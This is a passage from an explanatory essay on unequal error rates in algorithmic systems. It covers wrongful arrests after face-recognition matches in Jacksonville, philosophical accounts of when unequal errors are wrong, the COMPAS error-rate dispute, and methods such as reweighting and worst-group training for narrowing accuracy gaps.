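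A security camera had recorded the man. An officer used his phone to photograph the footage on a screen, and the lawsuit alleges that police used these pictures for the face search. The pictures had low resolution, and the man's face was turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search in FACES, a Florida police database that held more than 38 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. He then told the investigating officer that the software had found a "93% match" to Dillon.

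The software converts each face into a list of numbers, and the 93% score measures how similar two lists are. It is easily mistaken for the probability that both pictures show the same person. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong, however high its score. A larger database also increases the risk of a false match, as in NIST's calculations. If one stranger's image in ten million scored at least 93%, a search of 38 million images would return about four lookalikes.

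The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied any involvement, said where he lived and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who knew the suspect as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

The witness's choice mostly repeated the software's mistake, though it looked like independent confirmation. FACES had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the police had selected the other five because they resembled Dillon, so he was likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. Suppose a witness picks the right man 80% of the time when he is present. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, her choice multiplies the odds of the suspect's guilt by eight. If she would pick an innocent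 lookalike 60% of the time, it multiplies them by only 1.3.

Two days after the lineup, a search of licence-plate readers found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The officer did nothing more on the case for six months and then applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93% match and the lineup. According to the lawsuit, the application omitted the licence-plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular. The police never showed the photographs to the girl.

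A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail and raised his bond by borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. By then he had lost about a month's work and fallen behind on his rent. Clearing his record took almost a year, and his mugshot stayed online even longer.

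The software mistakenly returned a photograph of an innocent man who looked like the suspect. Face-search programs find similar faces, so their users should expect such errors, especially with poor pictures. Any of three people could still have prevented the arrest, but a sergeant passed on the score without explaining it, an investigator disregarded the evidence against the match, and a judge approved an incomplete application.

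Biometric Update reported that the police dispute part of this account. They say that they had evidence besides the face match and that two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph, whereas the lawsuit describes only one. A second witness would add little to the evidence if she also chose from a lineup built around the software's result.

Dillon's case shows how much a false match can harm anyone. It is not evidence of higher error rates for Black people, because the police file describes the man in the footage as white.

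### The other Jacksonville cases

Reporters described two more wrongful arrests by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in 2026. In the first, a man had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. The software matched surveillance footage to Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, and the buyer then picked him from a lineup. Richardson's wife says officers told her the match was 85%.

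Timecards later proved that Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away. By then he had spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and about 50 more in Jacksonville. He lost his job, and the family lost their home and car, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The software had made the same kind of error in Dillon's case, but Dillon spent one night in jail and Richardson nearly three months. The timecards might have cleared Richardson before his arrest if investigators had asked for them.

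The second man, whom reporters call Nick, faced charges of soliciting a child online. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). The lead officer had relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully, but she had not acted dishonestly, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026).

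Local officials knew that a match was not enough for an arrest. After Dillon's case, Jacksonville's sheriff said he would throw out any officer who offered him a face match as grounds for one. Police elsewhere have also ignored this rule. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arrested the software's top match without investigating first. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors in Britain found some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead.

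The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. Some of those arrested have received compensation. Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail, settled with a Louisiana sheriff for $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

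No one can calculate an error rate from these 15 cases. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and people may never learn that a face search led the police to them. The cases are also weak evidence about why harm falls unequally. By August 2023, six people had publicly reported being falsely accused after a face match, and the New York Times noted that all six were Black. Higher false positive rates for Black people could explain this, but so could their larger share of mugshot databases or more frequent searches for Black suspects.

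### When many systems fail the same people

The simple formula adds up errors as if each did the same damage. This can mislead when several institutions judge the same person, because an applicant one bank wrongly rejects can usually apply to another.

Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five banks, and each bank wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the banks' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so on average one person will get no loan. If all five use the same model with the same inputs and threshold, they will reject the same 10,000 people. There are 50,000 wrongful rejections either way, but in the second case 10,000 people get no loan from any of the five banks.

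Even when banks make errors independently, a group with a higher error rate is more likely to be shut out everywhere. If five banks each wrongly rejected 10% of applicants from one group and 20% from another, all five would reject about 1 in 100,000 applicants from the first group and 32 in 100,000 from the second. Few people would be affected, but the gap between the groups would grow from twofold at each bank to 32-fold across all five.

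Real systems tend to share errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) compared how often a set of models all failed the same person with how often they would if their errors were independent. They found that training the models on the same data reliably made shared failures more common.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found cases that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. Some of these shared errors may come from cases that are hard for any system, such as blurred photographs, so they don't prove that the developers used similar data.

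The Stanford audit of skin classifiers also implies a large overlap in the cancers they missed, though its samples were small. On the darkest skin, the miss rates of DeepDerm and ModelDerm add up to 165%, so at least 65% of the cancers must have been missed by both. On the lightest skin, at most 31% can have been missed by both, because DeepDerm missed only 31%. A second classifier was therefore much more likely to catch the first one's mistake if the patient had light skin.

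An error can also recur because many institutions share one system. At least 196 agencies had access to FACES in 2022. Dillon's photographs are still in it, according to the ACLU of Florida, so any of those agencies could match him to another crime.

### When poor recognition protects people

Being hard to recognise can sometimes benefit a group. Suppose a government uses cameras to find 2,000 people who attended a banned protest, 1,000 from each of two groups. If the system misses 10% of one group and 40% of the other, it finds 900 people from the first and 600 from the second. Better training data for the second group might close the gap by helping the government find 300 more protesters. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the software developer Nabil Hassein opposed making Black people easier for the police to recognise, on similar grounds.

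Face recognition errors can protect people from surveillance only when they are false negatives. The largest gaps that NIST found between groups were in false positives, which expose a group to false accusations. False negatives can also do harm by stopping someone from unlocking a phone or passing through an airport gate. If police were using cameras to find a kidnapper, a missed match could lead to the victim's death.

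## What would make an unequal error wrong

If poor recognition can sometimes protect a group, an unequal error rate can't be wrong simply because it is unequal. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what else would make it wrong. A third imaginary classifier helps show how their views differ. It reads handwritten exam answers, and its developer trained it on handwriting from thousands of right-handed pupils and 100 left-handed ones. It misreads 40% of left-handers' answers and 5% of everyone else's, the same error rates as the bird app and the skin classifier. A misread answer can lose a pupil a university place, which is a more serious harm than misidentifying a bird. But left-handed people are not generally poorer or less powerful than others.

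### Two kinds of complaint

A patient whose melanoma the skin classifier missed could make a comparative complaint, that the classifier served other people better. She could also make a non-comparative complaint, that the hospital owed her a system that worked, whatever anyone else received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the distinction to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that what a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes doesn't.

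One complaint can apply without the other. If the classifier missed 40% of cancers on everyone's skin, nobody could say that it served others better, but far more patients could say that it didn't work. If it missed 1% of cancers on dark skin and 0.1% on light skin, the miss rate would be ten times higher on dark skin, yet few people would call the product broken.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) puts the non-comparative complaint first. It argues that critics and regulators too often assume that AI systems work and debate only the ethics of using them, when many fail at their basic task. People can object to such a product without a theory of fairness. ModelDerm, one of the skin classifiers in the Stanford audit, missed most cancers even on the lightest skin, so it seems to be a bad product for everyone, though it is worse for some.

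This argument doesn't cover every case, because whether a product works depends on what its maker says it is for. Suppose the maker of the skin classifier labels it "for light skin only". The classifier now works as advertised, so a dark-skinned patient can no longer call it defective. She can still make the comparative complaint that companies built a working product for other people and none for her.

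It is also unclear how much accuracy people are owed. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that people have a legal or moral right to the most accurate tool available. A right to a reasonably accurate one is easier to defend. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, says that a procedure can be unfair because its risk of error is unreasonably high for everyone, but that it discriminates only if the risk is higher for one group than for another.

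### Harm

Perhaps an unequal error is wrong simply because it harms people. Thomsen defends this view in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, building on philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's work. He considers programs that, like the skin classifier, put one group at a disadvantage without using group membership as an input. He argues that this is morally bad when, and because, it causes harm.

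Thomsen argues that equal accuracy has no value of its own. If a hospital's program diagnoses tumours correctly in 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve the minority figure, the hospital could equalise the two only by misdiagnosing another 4% of majority patients. This would injure some people and help nobody, so Thomsen concludes that the hospital has no reason at all to do it.

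Some egalitarians would reply that the change improves equality, even if it makes matters worse overall. Thomsen answers that egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and that diagnostic accuracy is a poor guide to that. If the majority patients were already poorer and sicker than the minority, misdiagnosing more of them would make people's lives less equal.

On this account, a gap in accuracy is harmful only if someone could have done better. If the developer could improve the results for minority patients without worsening them for the majority, the extra misdiagnoses harm the minority patients. If the necessary data don't exist and no other method would do better, those misdiagnoses are still bad for the patients, but Thomsen says the program has not harmed them. Whether the skin classifier's extra errors are harmful therefore depends almost entirely on whether the developer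 could have obtained more photographs of cancers on dark skin.

The view faces an objection in cases where errors change who loses but not how many people lose. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection. If a university uses a program to rank several hundred applicants for 100 places, it will reject the same number of people no matter how the developer trains the program. Yet many people would call the result discriminatory if bad training shifted rejections from majority to minority applicants.

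Thomsen replies that the same rejection harms some people more than others. Members of disadvantaged groups often have fewer alternatives, so shifting rejections onto them increases the total harm. Unequal treatment can also hurt people the program didn't reject, by spreading stereotypes or destroying trust. This reply covers many real cases but not all. If the program wrongly favours men over women who have equally good alternatives, and nobody ever finds out, the harm is about the same as if it had favoured the women, but the rejected women still seem to have a complaint. Thomsen allows for this by claiming that harm can make discrimination bad, without claiming that only harm can.

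### Disrespect and demeaning treatment

Other accounts locate the wrong in how one person regards or treats another. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson argued that discrimination can be wrong because it fails to respect people as equals or as individuals who run their own lives. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argued that it is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth.

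One of Thomsen's own examples shows the appeal of these views. A hospital uses a diagnostic program for majority patients and flips a coin for minority patients. Thomsen can condemn this because coin-flipping causes more misdiagnoses and minority patients will feel humiliated if they learn of it. But suppose they never learn of it and, by extraordinary luck, every coin toss gives the right diagnosis. The hospital has harmed nobody, yet it has treated the minority patients as if their lives didn't matter.

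Disrespect can also occur without unequal error. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, imagines an employer who wants to avoid hiring women and therefore favours applicants from certain schools and with certain hobbies. But the employer's ideas about which ones are typical of men are so outdated that the policy doesn't disadvantage women. Thomsen concludes that the employer discriminated when he chose the policy, although the policy itself is harmless to women. An audit of the hiring results would not detect this discrimination.

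The main difficulty for these accounts is that a classifier has no attitudes, so, as Thomsen points out, a theory that depends on the discriminator's state of mind fits it badly. A defender could apply the theory to the developers instead. If a company tested its skin classifier only on light skin because nobody there cared about other patients, it showed them disrespect. But a well-meaning company with the same photographs might have built an identical classifier that made the same errors. Under the theory, only the first company would have acted wrongly. That seems right as a judgement of the companies but offers little to the second company's patients.

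Hellman's theory avoids this problem, because she holds that intentions shouldn't decide whether discrimination is permissible. When Google Photos labelled two Black people "gorillas", the label demeaned them, whatever the developers had intended. But most errors caused by missing data don't demean anyone. A false "benign" result, for example, looks the same to every patient who receives one. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) acknowledges that explicit sorting by race or sex is much more likely to demean people than a neutral rule with unequal effects.

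### Compounding an earlier injustice

In that article, Hellman offers a second account, based on how people came to be disadvantaged. She argues that everyone has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. Someone does this when they take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for an action that makes the victim worse off.

Hellman's main example is a life insurer that sets premiums according to risk. Amy's partner has abused her, and abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so the insurer charges her more. The insurer had nothing to do with the abuse, but its pricing adds a financial cost to what she has already suffered. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary rate, but recognises that an insurer acting alone might lose customers to cheaper competitors, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. In other cases, stronger reasons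 can outweigh the injustice. For example, if an applicant lacks skills because the government underfunded her school, an employer may still have good grounds to reject her.

The health-care program that predicted patients' costs fits this account well. If Black patients had lower costs partly because of unjust barriers to care, the program treated an effect of that injustice as a reason to give them less help. The skin classifier fits less well. Hellman does say that when injustice explains why a face recognition system was trained on few Black faces, it has made the data inaccurate. But the skin classifier reports "benign" because of how a lesion looks, not because of anything anyone has done to the patient. Its mistakes may worsen an old injustice without meeting Hellman's definition of compounding it.

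In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. He suggests that Amy's case troubles people largely because the insurer makes life harder for someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own. That reason would be just as strong if she had suffered an accident instead of a crime. Hellman is open to extending her principle to misfortune, but says she is more confident that it applies to injustice.

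Eidelson also describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has experienced little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications that reflects injustice to other people. The employer is not compounding an earlier wrong to her, yet the rejection seems objectionable for the same reason as in Hellman's cases. Eidelson explains this by saying that someone who profits from unjust conditions appears to accept them, which moves the account closer to the theories of disrespect.

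### Effects on social hierarchy

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, judge an algorithm by how its use affects society. They start from theories of racism as a system of unequal power rather than a set of prejudiced beliefs. In their view, the use of an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial inequality, even if nobody intended the harm and the algorithm makes no mistakes.

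Their best argument is that even a perfect predictor can make inequality worse. Suppose that prejudiced managers rarely promote Black employees. A hiring program that predicts promotions perfectly will give Black applicants lower scores, and the company will hire fewer of them. The program makes no errors, so there is no error gap, but it helps keep Black people out of good jobs.

The same reasoning can justify treating groups differently. Kassam and Marino endorse a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq for courts that use risk scores to predict crime. Huq argues that jailing people does more damage to Black communities in the United States than to white ones, so courts should require a higher score before they detain a Black suspect.

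Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group can't make up for unfairness to others. If a court wrongly labels a Black defendant dangerous, helping his neighbours through the same policy does not make its treatment of him fair. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. The reply is consistent, but it does not answer the defendant's own complaint. A theory of what is good for society may need a separate theory of what institutions owe each person.

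Eidelson accepts this division openly. He argues that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible trait such as race, because it feeds stereotypes and concentrates disadvantage in the same families and neighbourhoods. This gives institutions a reason to break up the pattern, whatever caused it, but he says the reason doesn't depend on any particular applicant having been wronged.

Both versions depend on predicting the consequences correctly. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its lending rules to approve more Black applicants. If many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes, the policy may leave the group worse off, and the original rules would have been better despite their larger racial gap. The dispute over making Black faces easier for police to recognise also depends on the consequences, because closing an error gap doesn't automatically reduce inequality.

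### Three classifiers with the same error rates

The theories agree about the bird app and mostly agree about the skin classifier, though for different reasons. They disagree about the exam reader.

| Possible ground of complaint | Bird app | Skin classifier | Exam reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't work | Yes, for warblers | Yes, for dark skin | Yes, for left-handers |
| It serves others better | No, every user gets the same errors | Yes | Yes |
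| It causes avoidable harm | Very little | Yes, if the developer could have found more images | Yes, since left-handed pupils are easy to find |
| It shows disrespect | No | If its makers disregarded dark-skinned patients | If its makers disregarded left-handers |
| It compounds an injustice | No | Arguably, if injustice explains the missing images | Probably not |
| It reinforces a hierarchy | No | Yes, where dark-skinned people already get worse care | No |

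A left-handed pupil who loses a university place because a program can't read her writing has a strong complaint. Thomsen's definition of discrimination can explain it, because the definition isn't restricted to groups that society treats as important, such as races or religions. Kassam and Marino write only about race in the United States, but extending their approach to other groups would not help her, because there is no hierarchy of right-handers over left-handers for the errors to reinforce. The developer's shortage of answers from left-handers probably doesn't stem from the time when many schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands.

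The case suggests that an unequal error can be wrong without reinforcing a hierarchy, though reinforcing one may explain why some such errors are worse than others. Hinsch argues that a single employer who refuses to hire women treats them unfairly, but that the specific wrong of discrimination arises only when many employers do the same, because the women then have nowhere else to go. The left-handed pupil will probably meet one bad exam reader in her life, while a dark-skinned patient may find that several skin classifiers, and some of the doctors who check them, do worse on skin like hers. If every exam board bought the same reader, the pupil's position would become more like the patient's.

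### The dispute over error rates

An auditor cannot work out from these theories which numbers to compare. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with that score were about equally likely to reoffend.

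Both claims can be true at once. ProPublica measured the false positive rate, the share of people who had not reoffended that the tool had flagged. Northpointe measured how many of the people who received each score went on to reoffend. For a yes-or-no prediction, the corresponding measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula in 2017 that connects the two measures. If *p* is a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, then:

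FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that share by 1 − p, the share of the group without the predicted trait, gives the formula for the false positive rate.

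Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people, but half of one group will reoffend and only 30% of the other:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if she belongs to the group with the higher base rate of reoffending. The developer can equalise the false positive rates only by making one of the other two measures unequal. This is the impossibility result, and it holds unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

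The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy obscures this conflict by defining the false positive rate, the measure ProPublica used, as the share of flagged people who lack the predicted trait. That share is 1 − positive predictive value, so under this definition groups with equal predictive value would always have equal false positive rates.

### Hellman's qualified defence of error rates

Hellman argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. A score's predictive value helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with that score. Fairness is mainly about how the judge treats him, and she thinks error rates are more relevant to that.

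Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because the balance between the two reflects how much each kind of mistake matters. Airport security searches many harmless passengers because missing a terrorist could be disastrous. Criminal courts instead follow the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied Blackstone's standard to white defendants and the airport's standard to Black defendants would be treating them unequally.

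Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a warning, not as proof of unfairness. In the table above, the ratio is 1 in one group and about 0.43 in the other, though a flag means the same thing in both. When one group has a higher base rate, a tool will tend to flag more of its members, rightly and wrongly, without anyone having decided to value their freedom less. For Hellman, the difference should prompt developers to check whether earlier injustice helps to explain the base rates and whether those rates are accurate, since arrest records also reflect where the police patrol.

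### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a perfectly fair program can fail ten of the eleven proposed statistical tests of fairness he examines, even when base rates are equal.

He imagines that each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A program reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, and the results are:

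| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The program makes twice as many errors in room B because more people there have coins that are hard to predict. It doesn't take rooms into account, and no better program is possible. Calibration within groups is the only test the program can't fail. It requires that, for example, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 get heads, whichever room they are in. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten tests is necessary for fairness.

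Like Hellman, Hedden denies that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but he allows that they can be evidence of unfairness. He also acknowledges that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being there doesn't affect their coins. The philosopher Lily Hu has challenged calibration, the one test he keeps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that a score calibrated for men and women may not be calibrated for every other group they belong to, and so may not mean the same thing for everyone, unless the program is perfectly accurate.

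The coin example is also a poor model of a data gap. Room B's extra errors are what Chen and colleagues call noise, because no available information could reduce them. To model a shortage of data, suppose nobody knows the coins' true chances, and an assistant labels each coin with the share of flips that land heads, using 1,000 flips per coin in room A but only three in room B. A coin from room B that lands heads three times gets the label 1.0, although such coins land heads only about 55% of the time. The program now makes avoidable errors in room B and fails Hedden's own test of calibration. The maker of the skin classifier therefore can't use his argument as a defence unless cancers on dark skin are inherently harder to recognise in photographs.

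### Hinsch's case for equal predictive value

Hinsch also thinks there is only one statistical test of a fair procedure, but he chooses equal predictive value. He argues that decision-makers should estimate the risk of error from the information they have. A bank knows that its program has flagged an applicant as a bad risk, but doesn't know whether she would repay. It therefore can't tell whether the false positive rate applies to her, since that rate describes only people who would repay. It does know that the predictive value applies, because she is one of the people the program has flagged.

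An airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb can use the false positive rate to work out his own risk of a false alarm. But Hinsch argues that security staff can't be obliged to act on something only the passenger knows.

Unlike Hedden, Hinsch connects his test directly to missing data. Fewer women than men hold leadership positions, so a hiring program has fewer examples of successful women to learn from. This makes its predictions about women less reliable, and a woman's low score is more likely than a man's to be a mistake. Hinsch calls this unfair even if the employer has no prejudice against women.

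Hedden's coin example also counts against Hinsch's test, because the predictive values are 75% in room A and 60% in room B. Hinsch does not address the example. The skin classifier shows a more practical difficulty. Suppose 100,000 patients with light skin and 100,000 with dark skin use the classifier, cancer is a tenth as common in those with dark skin, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients in each group. The last column shows the results if more training images reduce the miss rate on dark skin from 40% to 5%.

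| | Light skin | Dark skin | Dark skin, more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Cancers missed | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Flagged patients who have cancer | 16% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| "Benign" results that are wrong | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 19,000 |

Before the developer adds images, the classifier misses eight times as large a share of cancers on dark skin as on light skin, yet a "benign" result is slightly more reliable on dark skin. Anyone who checked only the reliability of "benign" results would overlook the problem. After the developer adds images, the classifier detects cancer equally well in both groups, but its positive predictive values still differ widely because the disease is rarer on dark skin. The hospital could bring them closer by flagging only the most suspicious lesions on dark skin, but it would then miss more cancers.

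Hinsch could still object to the missed cancers. He holds that even a fair procedure must not impose disproportionate burdens on individuals, and an untreated melanoma is a very heavy one. But he treats this as distributive justice, separate from discrimination. His test suits a bank or an employer, where the main danger is that someone is unfairly flagged and loses an opportunity. For medical screening, the false negative rate comes closer to what patients with cancer need to know.

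### Why the impossibility result doesn't excuse a data gap

The impossibility result is much narrower than a proof that unequal errors are inevitable, though a developer might cite it as one. The conflict comes from the factor p/(1 − p), which depends only on how common the predicted condition is in each group. Collecting more training data doesn't change how many people reoffend or have cancer, so it can't remove the conflict. But the formula doesn't prevent a developer from lowering all the error rates together.

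Suppose better data raised the PPV of the tool in the reoffending example from 70% to 90% and cut its false negative rate from 30% to 10%, in both groups. The false positive rates would fall from 30% to 10% in one group and from 13% to about 4% in the other. One rate would still be more than twice the other, because the base rates haven't changed, but the difference would shrink from 17 percentage points to less than 6. Hellman says more generally that the most promising way to make an algorithm fairer is to make it more accurate.

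A shortage of data also produces a different pattern of errors from a difference in base rates. In the reoffending example, one group has a higher false positive rate although a flag is equally reliable in both. When a classifier has learned too little about a group, it can do worse on that group by every measure. If cancer were equally common in both groups, the skin classifier would miss more cancers on dark skin, and its flags would also be less reliable there. Better images could improve both measures, and the developer would not have to choose between them.

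The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. Under their definition, the skin classifier is unfair if it can be fixed without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for light-skinned patients. The exam reader would not count as unfair, because left-handers are not a disadvantaged group, although its developer could fix it by collecting handwriting samples from a few thousand left-handed pupils.

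## What can be done about a gap, and at what cost

People judge a failure more harshly if someone could easily have prevented it, and some theories of unfairness also consider whether it was avoidable. Thomsen counts a gap as harmful only if someone could have done better, and Lazar and Stone ask whether developers could help the worse-off group without an unreasonable loss to others. Applying either view requires knowing whether a repair would work and what people would have to give up to make it.

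Suppose 1,000 more photographs of cancers on dark skin would cut the skin classifier's miss rate on those cancers from 40% to 5%. If there are 200 such cancers a year and one in ten missed cancers leads to a preventable death, the photographs would prevent about seven deaths a year. If clinics have the photographs and will supply them for $200,000, a developer who refuses to pay has little excuse. If nobody kept any photographs, collecting 1,000 would take at least five years. The developer isn't to blame for that delay, but still has to decide whether to sell the classifier in the meantime.

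### Collecting more data

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) recommend that developers measure each group's error on data the model hasn't seen, collect more examples from the group with the highest error, retrain the model and repeat the process.

Rolf and colleagues used a small sample of book reviews to forecast the best mix of two genres for the training data. The forecasts were unstable, but on average the recommended mix gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than either an equal split or a split that matched the population, without raising the overall error.

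More data of the same kind can't help if the labels measure the wrong thing, as in the health-care program, or if the available inputs don't distinguish the cases.

### Reweighting the examples

If new data are unavailable, the developer can make the existing examples from the smaller group count for more. The usual weight for an example from group g is:

weight = γ_g / α_g

Here γ_g is the group's share of the population and α_g is its share of the training set. Suppose 20% of patients have dark skin, but only 100 of 10,000 training images show it. Each of those images gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each image of light skin gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The weighted average error now equals the population's error in expectation.

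Weighting the 100 images of dark skin more heavily does not add new ones. If the model's true error rate on dark skin is 10%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 7 to 13 errors in 100 images. Each error adds 0.2 percentage points to the weighted average error rate, so that range spans 1.2 points. With 2,000 images of dark skin in an unweighted set of 10,000, equally likely swings would move the average by less than 0.3 points. Weighting also gives a single mislabelled photograph of dark skin as much influence as 25 photographs of light skin. Training therefore responds to accidents in the sample as well as to real patterns.

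In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, reweighting did little for random forests that predicted incomes or course certificates, and it increased the error on book reviews. For image classifiers, reweighting and related methods helped most when a group was almost absent from the training data, and less when the mix of groups was already good.

Another problem is that a large neural network can learn to classify every training image correctly. This leaves almost no loss on any image, and multiplying that loss by 20 still leaves it close to zero.

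A classifier reweighted by group can also miss a rare label. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, used artificial bank records modelled on real ones, in which 1.1% of cases were fraud and 4.3% of customers were 50 or older. When they balanced only the age groups, three of the four standard classifiers they tried caught no fraud. When they balanced both age and fraud, all four caught between 72% and 77% of it. The skin classifier's training data has the same two shortages, of cancers and of images of dark skin.

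Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities was larger. The city changed the weights of past cases by nationality and outcome. In testing, the nationality gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

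In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations without becoming much better at finding faulty applications, and the city shelved it that November. Lighthouse Reports could not determine why the bias had reversed. One known weakness was that investigators had found fault with more than half of the cases in the training data, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Weights chosen to balance past cases may not work for future applicants.

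### Training for the worst-off group

Another method changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the model that minimises:

the largest, over all groups g, of (average loss in group g)

In practice, the procedure keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

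The gains are very large on some standard tests. Waterbirds is a collection of pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land, so classifiers tend to rely on the background. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) compares results on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Classifiers got 45.9% of those pictures right with ordinary training, 91.4% with worst-group training, and 92.9% when only the network's last layer was retrained on balanced data. The comparison slightly overstates the gains, because the figures for the two remedies come from an earlier paper that used a larger network. Both remedies also need group labels, which many collections of skin images lack.

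Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They compared 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image collections, and tuned the ordinary training as carefully as the other methods. For each method, the table shows the number of collections in which it had each effect on the two groups, relative to ordinary training.

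| Method | Both groups at least as well off | Worse-off group gains, better-off group loses | Both groups lose | Worse-off group loses, better-off group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alterations to training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced sampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Separate classifier for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst-group training | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
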